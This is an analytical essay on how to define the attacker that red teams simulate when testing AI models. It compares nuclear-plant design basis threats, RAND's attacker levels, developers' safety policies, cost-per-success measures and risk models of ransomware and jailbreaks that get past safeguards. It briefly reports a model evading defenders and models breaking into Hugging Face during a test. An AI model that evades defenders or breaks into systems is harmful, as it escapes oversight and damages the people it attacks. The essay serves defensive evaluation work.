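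The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly made them faster and let them attack more targets. That conclusion is now out of date, since by July 2026 OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Even in 2025 the simulated attacker was limited, because the model could run only 30 commands per challenge. The more lasting finding is that developers mostly tested how well models exploit flaws and often overlooked how well they hide from defenders, which this model did better.

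### Attackers who have not acted yet

The main objection to imitating observed attackers is that records of past attacks can't include people who haven't attacked yet or harms that haven't happened. If nobody has used an AI model to make a biological weapon, there is no record of how someone did it. The records also leave out attackers whom nobody caught. AI companies' reports on misuse of their own models have the same bias.

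Supporters of imitation reply that analysts can extend scenarios to future threats. Under DORA, one scenario in each test may involve an expected future threat, or even a fictional one. The ECB calls this "scenario-X" and suggests using it for methods that nobody has seen yet. If the bank didn't choose one at the start, the testers can turn an existing scenario into one during the attack if the bank and the authority agree. Sinha and colleagues also accept speculative attackers, as long as the assumptions are realistic and the red team sticks to them.

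Rodriguez and colleagues offer a more systematic way to make these projections. Their example is APT42, an Iranian state-backed espionage group that deceives people to get into their organisations' networks. A red team would start with the group's known methods, then add AI at the stages where attackers already use it or where tests show that it would save them money. Nobody has observed the resulting attacker, but evidence supports each change from the real group.

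The cost figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. In an attack with the average division of costs, an AI model that made preparing the tools 90 per cent cheaper would cut the total cost by about 32 per cent. Even if the tools became free, the attacker would still have to pay the other 64 per cent. Researching the target would then be the most expensive stage, so a forward-looking red team should expect the next important savings there. This calculation leaves out people who couldn't previously complete one of the steps at any price they could pay.

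Projection is most convincing when only one thing changes, such as a known group getting a better model, and much weaker when the attacker, the method and the harm are all new. The EU rules allow one forward-looking scenario in a test with at least three, which is reasonable for banks because criminals and states have attacked them for years. An AI developer could use a similar balance when testing its defences against theft, since groups known to steal other companies' secrets could also target its models. In tests of whether attackers can get a model's help with biological weapons, nearly every scenario would have to be forward-looking. Zhang's terrorism records offer a rough guide to an attacker's money and time, but the developer would have to use judgement to choose most of the other features.

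## The case for fixing a reference attacker in advance

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long had to make this kind of judgement, because intelligence about plots against nuclear power plants is scarce. Since the late 1970s, it has specified the attack that plants must be able to defend against, called the *design basis threat*. Owners plan their defences around it, and mock attackers in exercises must stay within it.

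Similarly, Zhang wants AI developers to fix a reference attacker before testing begins and base the red team's skills, budget and time on that attacker's description. Outsiders could then compare results across developers, and nobody could decide after a bad result that the attacker had been unrealistically strong.

### What a nuclear plant has to withstand

The public part of the design basis threat is in the US Code of Federal Regulations, under *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*. The attackers it describes have military training, are willing to kill and to die, and know which equipment to destroy. They may attack in one or more groups, through one or more entrances. They carry silenced automatic weapons and explosives, and can use vehicles on land and water. An insider may help them by passing on information, disabling alarms or joining the fighting. Plants must also prepare for bombs carried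 by land vehicle or boat, a cyberattack and a threat from their own staff.

The regulation doesn't specify the number of attackers or the size of the bomb. The NRC tells plant owners these figures but keeps them from the public, since they could help someone plan an attack. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes how the NRC arrives at them. NRC staff read intelligence reports to learn who has used each weapon or tactic, how often, in what sort of country and how well guarded the target was. The number of attackers they recommended in 2003 was within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger number, but thought the authorities would be more likely to discover a bigger cell before it could attack.

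The NRC sets the design basis threat below the worst imaginable attack because it reasons that a private security force can't be expected to stop everything. In 2006 the design basis threat included no attack from the air. A 1967 rule also excuses nuclear plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". Officials wrote that rule with a possible Cuban attack on Florida in mind.

The NRC tests the plants with mock attacks, called *force-on-force* exercises. When GAO reviewed them, a plant typically faced three attacks over three days. A professional team tried to reach a "target set", the minimum equipment that saboteurs would have to disable to release radiation. The team was limited to the number of people and the weapons, explosives and tactics in the design basis threat. A plant that clearly defeated the first two attacks could volunteer to face a stronger attacker.

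Because of these limits, a win means that the guards stopped an attacker with known capabilities, and the plant's operators can't dismiss a loss as unfair. The exercise can still mislead if the guards know too much about the attack beforehand. At one plant, GAO's observers saw a lapse in secrecy that may have let the guards know what was coming.

### Who can weaken the attacker

GAO criticised how the NRC had revised the design basis threat after the attacks of September 11, 2001. NRC staff showed a draft to the nuclear industry, which objected to some of the weapons, arguing that they were too expensive to defend against or that only an enemy state would use them. The staff then removed certain weapons and decided against including a larger vehicle bomb. NRC officials said they had changed their minds because of further analysis, including of the intelligence, and not because of the industry's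 objections. GAO did not find that the industry had dictated the changes, but it concluded that the process "created the appearance" that it had.

The NRC's commissioners then removed two more weapons that the staff thought terrorists could plausibly use, and reduced the weight of equipment each attacker could carry. They based these changes on what a private security force could reasonably defend against, but had no written criteria for what was reasonable. GAO recommended that the NRC write such criteria and keep the industry's comments away from the staff who assess threats.

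In its reply, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it had deliberately asked for comments while still drafting, largely because plants needed better security soon after September 11. According to GAO's follow-up, it later arranged for its threat analysts to give senior managers an initial assessment before it asked the industry for comments. Commission officials were less keen on detailed criteria, which they said would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

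Cost is again affecting the tests. On 3 April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved changes that keep the aims of security inspections but use about half the resources, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that by 2028 plant owners will run the mock attacks themselves while the NRC observes. The NRC will still choose the target and approve the scenario, but will spend 149 to 170 hours a year on these inspections instead of 287. It will also stop labelling results "effective" or "ineffective".

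Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that owners can make the mock attacks more realistic because they know their plants best, and that both sides will learn more if the exercises aren't scored. Both points are plausible. But owners will now help plan the attacks on their own defences, and without a verdict it will be harder to tell whether a plant stopped the reference attacker. The test can therefore get easier even if the description of the attacker stays the same.

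In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed looser security rules more generally. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that the changes would save the industry and the NRC between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that plant owners could use the new rules to weaken their protection dramatically.

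### RAND's five levels

AI companies worried about theft can choose a reference attacker from the five-level scale of *operational capacity* (OC) in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Equipment and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited professional skill in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place beforehand |
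| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider already has access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading states and similar institutions | 100, with experience in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
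| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | As OC4, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The levels grade operations, not organisations. An experienced hacker who sends the same crude attack to everyone is running an OC1 operation. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but reserve OC5 operations for a few targets.

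The budget figures are upper limits. They rise tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so a group with $20,000 is in the same range as one with $1 million.

The budgets also leave out what attackers already own. At OC4, $10 million is only $100,000 for each person's year of work, but these people start with tools and infrastructure their state has already paid for. RAND warns that one more attack costs such a state much less than developing the capability from scratch. A red team that started with $10 million and nothing else would therefore be weaker than an OC4 attacker.

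RAND matches each level of attacker with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. To decide which defences each security level needs, its researchers listed 38 methods that could help someone steal a model's weights. They asked experts how likely each method was to work for a single operation at each OC level, against an average technology company with basic protection. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. As a rule, a defence belongs in the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1. RAND's scores for five of the methods show how this works:

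| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defence starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

RAND then adjusted the lists in discussion with experts, partly to add backup defences. A company that followed the rule alone could leave itself open to a method with a 15 per cent chance of working. If ten attackers tried it independently, the chance of at least one success would be about 80 per cent, although each method is usually only one step in a theft. RAND also makes a weaker claim at the top of the scale. It says an SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority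 operations by states.

RAND has since used the same five attackers to study the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the OC definitions unchanged and matches them with five new "insight security levels". These build on the levels for weights, because an insight can leak in ways that a file of several terabytes can't, such as being overheard at a party or read off a screen. Experts thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

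A company may therefore need different defences against the same attacker, depending on what it wants to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably defend its weights against OC4 attackers but its insights only against OC2, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Their framework describes what each choice would require and leaves the decision to the company.

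Neither report specifies in its definitions what AI models the attackers have. The definitions can accommodate AI to some extent, because RAND grades an operation by comparing it with what a given number of people could do. If one person with AI agents can match ten experienced professionals, the operation belongs in OC3. But the company still has to work out whether such people exist, and the scale doesn't help with that.

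### How AI companies describe attackers

Zhang's survey covers the frontier safety policies of twelve developers as of 21 April 2026. These policies set out which dangerous capabilities trigger which protections, and companies can revise them at any time. Anthropic's was 19 days old on that date and Meta's was 13 days old, so the survey may not reflect what the policies contain now.

| Developer | Attacker seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Attacker using a model for hacking |
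|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | "Moderately skilled", for example with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree; for novel threats, teams that include experts | No description |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| Microsoft | People with a scientific or technical education; experts with a PhD | From "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |
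| G42 | Someone with introductory biology; "a determined actor" | "A determined actor" |

Educational levels are the most useful of these descriptions, because an evaluator can recruit people who have a science degree and no training in weapons. But an educational level doesn't specify how long the attackers would work or what they could buy. The undergraduate in Magic's policy is the only attacker in the survey with a figure for both time and money. An evaluator can infer almost nothing about an attacker's education, time or budget from the word "determined".

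Vague descriptions also make it hard to check the companies' other promises. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate "the high end" of the effort attackers would put into getting help from a model, and Microsoft wants evaluators to account for attackers' resources. Zhang argues that nobody can check whether a test is realistic without knowing which attacker it should resemble. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have the most reason to be specific, because they can't withdraw a model after releasing it. Yet they have published the least, and have largely not described their attackers in public.

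Google DeepMind judges that the people who gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be capable thieves. If so, a company can prepare for a weaker thief than it would if every dangerous user were also a capable hacker. Because DeepMind names a level on a shared scale, RAND's OC3, anyone who doubts the claim can look up what that level means and dispute it.

This argument works for a terrorist who has to steal the model personally, but the thief and the eventual user may be different people, so a company also has to consider who might pass a stolen model on. RAND's OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and either could sell the model or post it online. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A stolen model is also cheap to use, since RAND put the computing cost in 2024 at less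 than half a US cent for about 750 words.

### Six grades instead of one

RAND put all of an attacker's resources on one scale to make comparison easier, and acknowledged that this is a simplification. Zhang instead grades each of the six components of attacker strength separately.

| Component | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Writes prompts | Runs own models | Builds automated workflows around models | Alters a model's weights | Makes breakthroughs |
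| Knowledge of the target field | None | Knows the concepts, can follow instructions | Can plan an approach | Can carry it out and solve problems alone | Mastery |
| Organisation | One to four people | About 4 to 12, informally led | 12 to 30, with set roles | 30 to 100, with central command | More than 100, with lasting institutional knowledge |
| Infrastructure | What anyone can get | Restricted facilities that others control | Facilities the attacker controls | Large, permanent facilities | No such tier |
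| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Zhang took the tiers from several fields. The organisation tiers are largely based on a study of 254 cases of terrorism, which classified groups by whether they had leaders, specialised roles and a central command. The knowledge tiers draw on research into weapons programmes, which found that a lack of practical know-how often held them back. The money and time tiers use records of how much attackers spent and how long they took.

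An attacker's profile consists of one tier from each row, or a range of tiers where the evidence is unclear. This allows 12,500 profiles, compared with RAND's five levels. Zhang's five-person criminal gang, for example, fits none of RAND's levels well. Its budget would put it in OC3, but it spends a week at most on an attack, which is closer to OC1. A test at OC3 would assume the gang spends months on an attack, and a test at OC1 would leave out most of its budget. RAND's simpler scale is still more convenient for choosing a company-wide level of security, which has to stop many kinds of attacker at once.

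Zhang proposes that developers commit to a profile before they see any results. The developer would describe its attackers in its safety policy, using all six components. When it released the model, it would explain how each test had reflected them. An independent body would audit both documents and check that the developer had tested as described. It would also file each test's profile, dated before the results were known, in a public registry that left out dangerous details.

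The idea comes from medicine and economics, where researchers register how they will analyse a trial before they run it, so that they can't choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. Zhang also cites a study of six agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social record. The correlations between their ratings were only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies chose to measure different things. AI developers could likewise report on the same danger while assuming different attackers, and readers might not notice.

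Registration would reveal whether a developer had changed the attacker, but it wouldn't stop the developer from choosing a weak one. A developer could also run a private trial, find out which attackers the model can withstand, and register one of those. The auditor would need to see the earlier tests as well as the registered one.

### From a profile to a red team

Zhang advises testing whether a model supplies the knowledge the gang lacks, but leaves most of the test's design to the developer. The specification below is for a capability test on a simulated company, and every choice marked "illustrative" could reasonably be different.

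| Part of the test | Specification | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model help the gang to copy a customer database from the simulated company? | Zhang's aim; the company and database are illustrative |
| Team | Five people, informally led, who can build workflows around AI models. They know basic security concepts but nothing about the company | Profile |
| Comparison | Four teams with the tested model, and four with everything except that model | Illustrative |
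| Models | The tested model through an ordinary paid account, plus any open-weight model, including versions that other people have altered. The team may not retrain a model itself | The skill tier rules out retraining; the rest is illustrative |
| Equipment | Commercially available attack tools and rented servers, ready before the start | Profile; having them ready is illustrative |
| Budget | $200,000 per team for computing power, tools and services, not counting the testers' wages | Profile allows $50,000 to $1 million; the figure is illustrative |
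| Duration | Seven days including research on the company, after one day to learn the test environment | Profile allows one to seven days; the exact times are illustrative |
| Stopping rule | Stop when a referee confirms that the team has the database, when seven days have passed or when the money runs out. Stop immediately if the attack reaches a real system | Illustrative |

The practice day follows Zhang's advice to allow for warm-up time, since real criminals would already know their own tools. The stopping rule prevents the developer from ending the test early because the team looks stuck, or extending it because the team is close to succeeding. The test needs comparison teams because this gang might succeed without the tested model.

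Very different specifications can fit the same registered profile. One developer could give the team $50,000 and a single day, while another could give it $1 million and a week. The registry should therefore hold the specification as well as the profile.

Zhang's description of the gang is also inconsistent. Zhang grades the gang's skill as tier 3, the tier for people who build workflows around models, but describes it as "intermediate", the name for tier 2. Zhang's infrastructure grade is for attackers who control their own, yet the gang rents its servers. If the lower grade for skill is correct, the red team should not build automated workflows, and without them it could get much less out of the model. The specification uses the higher grade because a red team that is too weak could give false assurance.

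A careful specification doesn't guarantee a clear result either. If each team with the model had a one-in-four chance of succeeding, all four would fail about a third of the time. The developer would need 11 teams to bring the chance of them all failing below 5 per cent, and their budgets alone could total $2.2 million.

### Convenient attackers and round numbers

The most serious objection is that a company can choose an attacker it already knows how to stop. Cost affected the design basis threat even though an independent agency sets it, whereas AI companies write their own safety policies. GAO's remedy would also help here. One group would estimate what attackers can do, and another would decide how much of that the company will defend against. The company would record both the estimate and the decision.

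Readers could then see how the decision differs from the estimate. Because the NRC's staff had recommended specific weapons in writing, GAO could identify which ones the commissioners had removed. If a company describes the attacker only as "well-resourced", nobody can tell what it left out.

A company can legitimately defend against less than the full threat when full protection would be too burdensome. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting insights against OC4 or OC5 attackers would change how a company works, for example by restricting researchers' travel and communication, and might require government help. A company that can't do this should admit that its defences stop at OC3, instead of describing states as weaker than they are. This is only a partial answer, because putting the limit in writing doesn't make the company defend against more.

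Another objection is that round numbers make the estimates look more certain than they are. RAND describes its levels as thresholds on a continuum, and its scores as a rough average of what experts thought. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. RAND also gives reasons why its assessments may underestimate the threat. One is that most of the advanced state attacks its interviewees knew of had never become public.

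The reply is that "well-resourced" is just as uncertain as "$10 million" and harder to correct. If investigators find a criminal gang that spent $3 million on one attack, anyone can see that RAND's OC3 budget was too low for that gang. Developers can also use Zhang's ranges, or test against attackers slightly stronger and weaker than the reference attacker to see whether the result changes. This reply is convincing for criminals, about whom there is more evidence, but for states it is safer to treat RAND's figures as a minimum.

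Reference attackers can also become outdated. The NRC reviews the terrorist threat every six months, but by 2006 it had revised the design basis threat only twice. The first revision followed the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and an intrusion at a nuclear plant that year, and the second followed September 11. Both times, a real attack had shown what the reference attacker was missing. AI developers would have to update theirs much more often, because each new model can change what an attacker can do. Zhang would have auditors check the tests at every major model release, which would be a natural time to revise the attacker too. The attacker only has to stay fixed from the start of a test until its results are in.

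## The case for estimating the cost and probability of attack

The description of a reference attacker includes a budget and a deadline, but not how many such attackers exist, how often they will try or how often they will succeed. People who hold the fourth view want developers to estimate these numbers. A defence is then good enough if an attack costs more than likely attackers would pay, or if the expected harm stays below a limit set in advance. The red team needs to be strong enough to measure the cost of an attack or the expected harm, depending on which test the developer uses.

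### Scoring an attack in points

Certification laboratories have long used a simple version of this idea. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, an evaluator who finds a possible attack works out its *attack potential*, a score for the effort it takes. These points come from the 2017 edition of the evaluation methodology, which a 2022 edition has since succeeded:

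| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 10 for three months, 17 for six months, 19 for longer (with steps between) |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several kinds of custom-built 9 |

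The evaluator adds up the points. A total of up to 9 is "basic", 10 to 13 "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and anything above that "beyond high". A product resists attackers whose level is below that of the easiest attack that works.

Suppose an expert (6) can extract the secret key from a firewall in three weeks (4), with restricted design documents (3), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4). These scores total 18, so the attack needs moderate potential and the firewall resists attackers only up to enhanced-basic potential. If an AI model let a merely proficient attacker (3) finish in a week (1), the total would drop to 12, and the same firewall would resist only attackers with basic potential.

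Similar totals can describe very different attackers, as with Zhang's microbiologist and criminal gang. A layman who needs six months and nothing else scores 17, one point less than the expert with the design documents. The score also doesn't measure how often the attack works or whether anyone would bother to try it.

### What a success costs

When an AI model carries out the attack itself, evaluators can directly measure the *expected cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The term comes from Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*.

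If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. At $50 an attempt and a 2 per cent success rate, that is $2,500. An attacker with only $1,000 can make 20 attempts, and the chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. The chance rises to about 64 per cent with $2,500 and to 90 per cent with $5,700.

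These chances assume that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt. Suppose instead that the model always breaks into one system in 50 and never into the other 49. Someone who tries each system once still pays $2,500 per success on average. But someone who wants to get into one particular system finds out on the first attempt whether the model can do it, so spending the other $950 on more attempts doesn't improve the odds.

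Irregular reports a leading model's results on two of Irregular's hacking challenges. The model exploited a misused cryptographic scheme in 1.7 per cent of runs, at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. It completed a harder challenge, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, in 4.16 per cent of runs, at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Even the harder attack therefore costs just under the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur, despite success rates that look low.

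The $965 figure depends partly on the test's design. Successful runs of the harder challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while failed runs could continue for up to 1,000 steps. An attacker who gave up on hopeless runs sooner might pay far less. The figure may also be imprecise, because the 4.16 per cent success rate could come from a single success in 24 runs. If so, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 21 per cent, and a success could cost anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

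Irregular also wants evaluators who never see a success to report how much they spent, since giving up after $2 is very different from giving up after $10,000. As a rough statistical rule, if independent attempts have all failed, the expected cost per success is probably at least a third of the total spent. A $10,000 test with no successes therefore suggests a cost of at least $3,300, while a $2 test suggests only that the cost is at least 67 cents.

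The owner can set the size of a test by continuing until it has cost as much as the relevant attacker could afford. Irregular recommends adding a margin because attackers may have better tools or pay less. It also recommends repeating tests as prices fall.

The measure suits criminals who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. A state attacking one closely watched system cares more about the chance of success in the first few attempts, because a failure may alert the defenders or close off that route for good.

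### A model of cybercrime in dollars

Cost per success still doesn't show how much harm to expect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, with and without AI. They range from an amateur diverting invoice payments to a leading state stealing weapons designs. Each combines one of RAND's five levels of attacker capability with a type of target and a method of attack. The researchers favoured common, realistic attacks and included only those where they expected AI to help, so the nine can't show how much AI helps attackers in general.

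For each kind of attack, they multiplied four numbers:

*yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success*

Their most detailed example is ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. In it, a gang of about ten gets in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the victim's data, encrypts the originals and demands payment. The researchers first estimated a baseline without useful AI, using records from police, government agencies, security companies and the press. An outside expert then reviewed the baseline.

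No one publishes the number of such gangs, so they estimated it in stages. They assumed that 700 groups or individuals rent ransomware from its developers, and that about 200 of these are ten-person gangs. They estimated that 40 per cent of the gangs attack businesses of this size, 40 per cent of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29 per cent of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.

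The researchers had three estimates of how many attempts each gang makes a year. The gang's working hours allowed about 150, past successes implied 350, and the income needed to keep the members motivated implied 400. The researchers chose 200, giving most weight to the working hours.

They took the steps of the attack from ATT&CK and assumed that the gang must succeed at all of them. Two preparatory steps always succeed in the baseline. The others are less certain:

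| Step | Most likely chance of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 25–90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gathering data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Controlling the attack remotely | 90% | 80–100% |
| Sending the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
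| Encrypting systems | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4 per cent chance of success. Each success costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, counting the roughly 70 per cent of victims who don't pay. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would cause about $102 million of damage a year.

These figures also matter for red teams. A gang with a 6.4 per cent chance of success per attempt and 200 attempts a year would succeed about 13 times a year. A red team with the same ability that attacked one business once would fail 94 per cent of the time, and its report would look reassuring. To represent the gang, the red team would need many attempts, or help past the early steps so that it could test the later ones.

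### Adding AI to the estimate

Murray and colleagues put the numbers into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. The chance that each step succeeds depends on whether the previous one did and on how capable the attacker's AI is. They measured that capability with two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench has real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for.

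The benchmarks match real attacks only loosely. Neither tests deception or bargaining, so the researchers linked ransom negotiation to puzzles that include cryptography. They also represented an AI model by the hardest task it could do and assumed it could do all the easier ones. In their best BountyBench result, a model solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. They treated it as able to solve the 14 easiest, although it had failed 12 of those.

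Experts then estimated what each of five levels of AI ability would mean for a real gang. The researchers used a version of the *Delphi method*, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and estimate again. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For ten quantities at each level, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

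This took so much work that the nine experts covered only ransomware against smaller businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five kinds of specialist. They also ran these simulated experts on the small-business scenario for comparison. A computer drew 100,000 random combinations from the simulated experts' ranges, which gave these estimates of yearly damage:

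| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the range in the first row is about 200 times the bottom. The $1 million difference between the baseline of $102 million and the simulated figure with AI doesn't measure how much AI added. The baseline multiplies single best guesses, whereas the simulation draws from whole ranges, and multiplying the most likely values doesn't generally give the most likely value of the product. In the simulation, most steps became more likely to succeed with AI, yet the most likely value for the overall chance of success was 1.6 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent in the baseline.

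The human experts expected AI to increase the damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 per cent lower. This makes the results for the other eight scenarios doubtful, because nobody checked them against a human panel. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate such simulated panels, cites an earlier study in which AI ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with human ones.

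The AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. It appeared to reduce the damage from state espionage and from ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to their method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the baseline's most expensive outcomes. They found no consistent sign that AI helps weak attackers more than strong ones, and advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

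### From red-team effort to risk

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use everything an AI model is capable of, as if it had no safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, estimate how much safeguards reduce the risk. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer would work through these steps:

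1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what the novice would need to ask.
2. Each member of the red team tries to get useful answers to them. The developer records how many requests the tester has fulfilled after each period of work.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Testers keep their accounts but take a time penalty, which comes from a separate test of how long it takes to get a new account.
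4. Experts estimate how many novices try each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success does, and how the chance of success grows with time. They estimate that last relationship both without the model and with a version that has no safeguards.
5. The developer adds the red team's time to the novice's and recalculates the risk.

A novice makes *Q* requests a day, and getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes *E(r)* extra days. The novice therefore needs *r/Q + E(r)* days to reach the chance of success that an unguarded model would give after *r/Q* days. The yearly risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over how long novices persist.

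Suppose ten novices try each year, each successful attack does $100 million of damage, and anyone who gets 300 answers has a 20 per cent chance of success. (All the numbers are invented.) With an unguarded model and five requests a day, the work takes 60 days, and 40 per cent of novices last that long. The expected damage is 10 × 0.4 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $80 million a year. If the red team finds that the safeguards add 100 days, and only 5 per cent of novices would last 160 days, the expected damage drops to $10 million a year. If the expected damage without any model is $2 million a year, the unguarded model adds $78 million a year and the guarded one adds $8 million.

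A red team that is too weak takes longer to get past the safeguards, which makes the calculated risk too low. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers who are more skilled than the novices on average, have at least the same resources and earn large sums for succeeding. Because the argument covers only novices, the team doesn't need to be able to imitate a state. The developer must show separately that the model doesn't add serious risk in other ways.

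The testers continue after release, and may look for jailbreaks on black markets just as a novice could. If someone discovered a jailbreak that cut the 100 days to 10, and 35 per cent of novices would persist for 70 days, the expected damage in the example would rise to $70 million. The developer would have one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for an attack that takes a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

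They call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and accept that some of its assumptions are false, including that the number of attempts each year is fixed. An AI model that makes an attack easier may also attract people who would never have tried, so Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers separately for each level of AI. A developer could combine the two approaches, but the combined estimate would depend on even more expert guesses.

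### Whether experts can answer such narrow questions

Some of the questions were very hard. An expert on the ransomware panel had to estimate how likely a gang would be to move between a victim's machines, assuming it had succeeded at the previous step and had an AI model that could solve a cryptography puzzle called "Shuffled AES". The estimate had to cover every such move. Many of the experts found it hard to reason from benchmark tasks to ransom negotiation. One gave the same estimate for a quantity at every level of AI ability, and another estimate was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

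Small errors can also compound. The panel estimated AI's effect on five of the nine uncertain steps. If each of those five estimates were 10 per cent too low, the estimated overall chance of success would be 41 per cent too low. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out, but experts who read the same reports may well make the same mistakes.

It might therefore be better to show experts everything known about an AI model and ask them how much damage it will do in a year. They could then allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out. For example, an attack that becomes very profitable will attract more criminals, and businesses that lose enough money will improve their defences. Murray and colleagues hold defences constant, partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

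A single overall guess is hard to correct because nobody can see which part of it is wrong. The ransomware baseline has each part written down, so a reader can find two problems and recalculate the total. First, two of the three estimates of yearly attempts, 350 and 400, assume that about 10 per cent of attempts succeed, but the researchers' own table gives 6.4 per cent. Using 6.4 per cent raises the estimates to about 550 and 625, both above the 500 that the researchers treat as the top of the plausible range. Second, the 350 may be too high because much of the evidence behind it counts successes per ransomware customer, which can mean a whole gang, but the researchers treat them as successes per person and multiply by ten.

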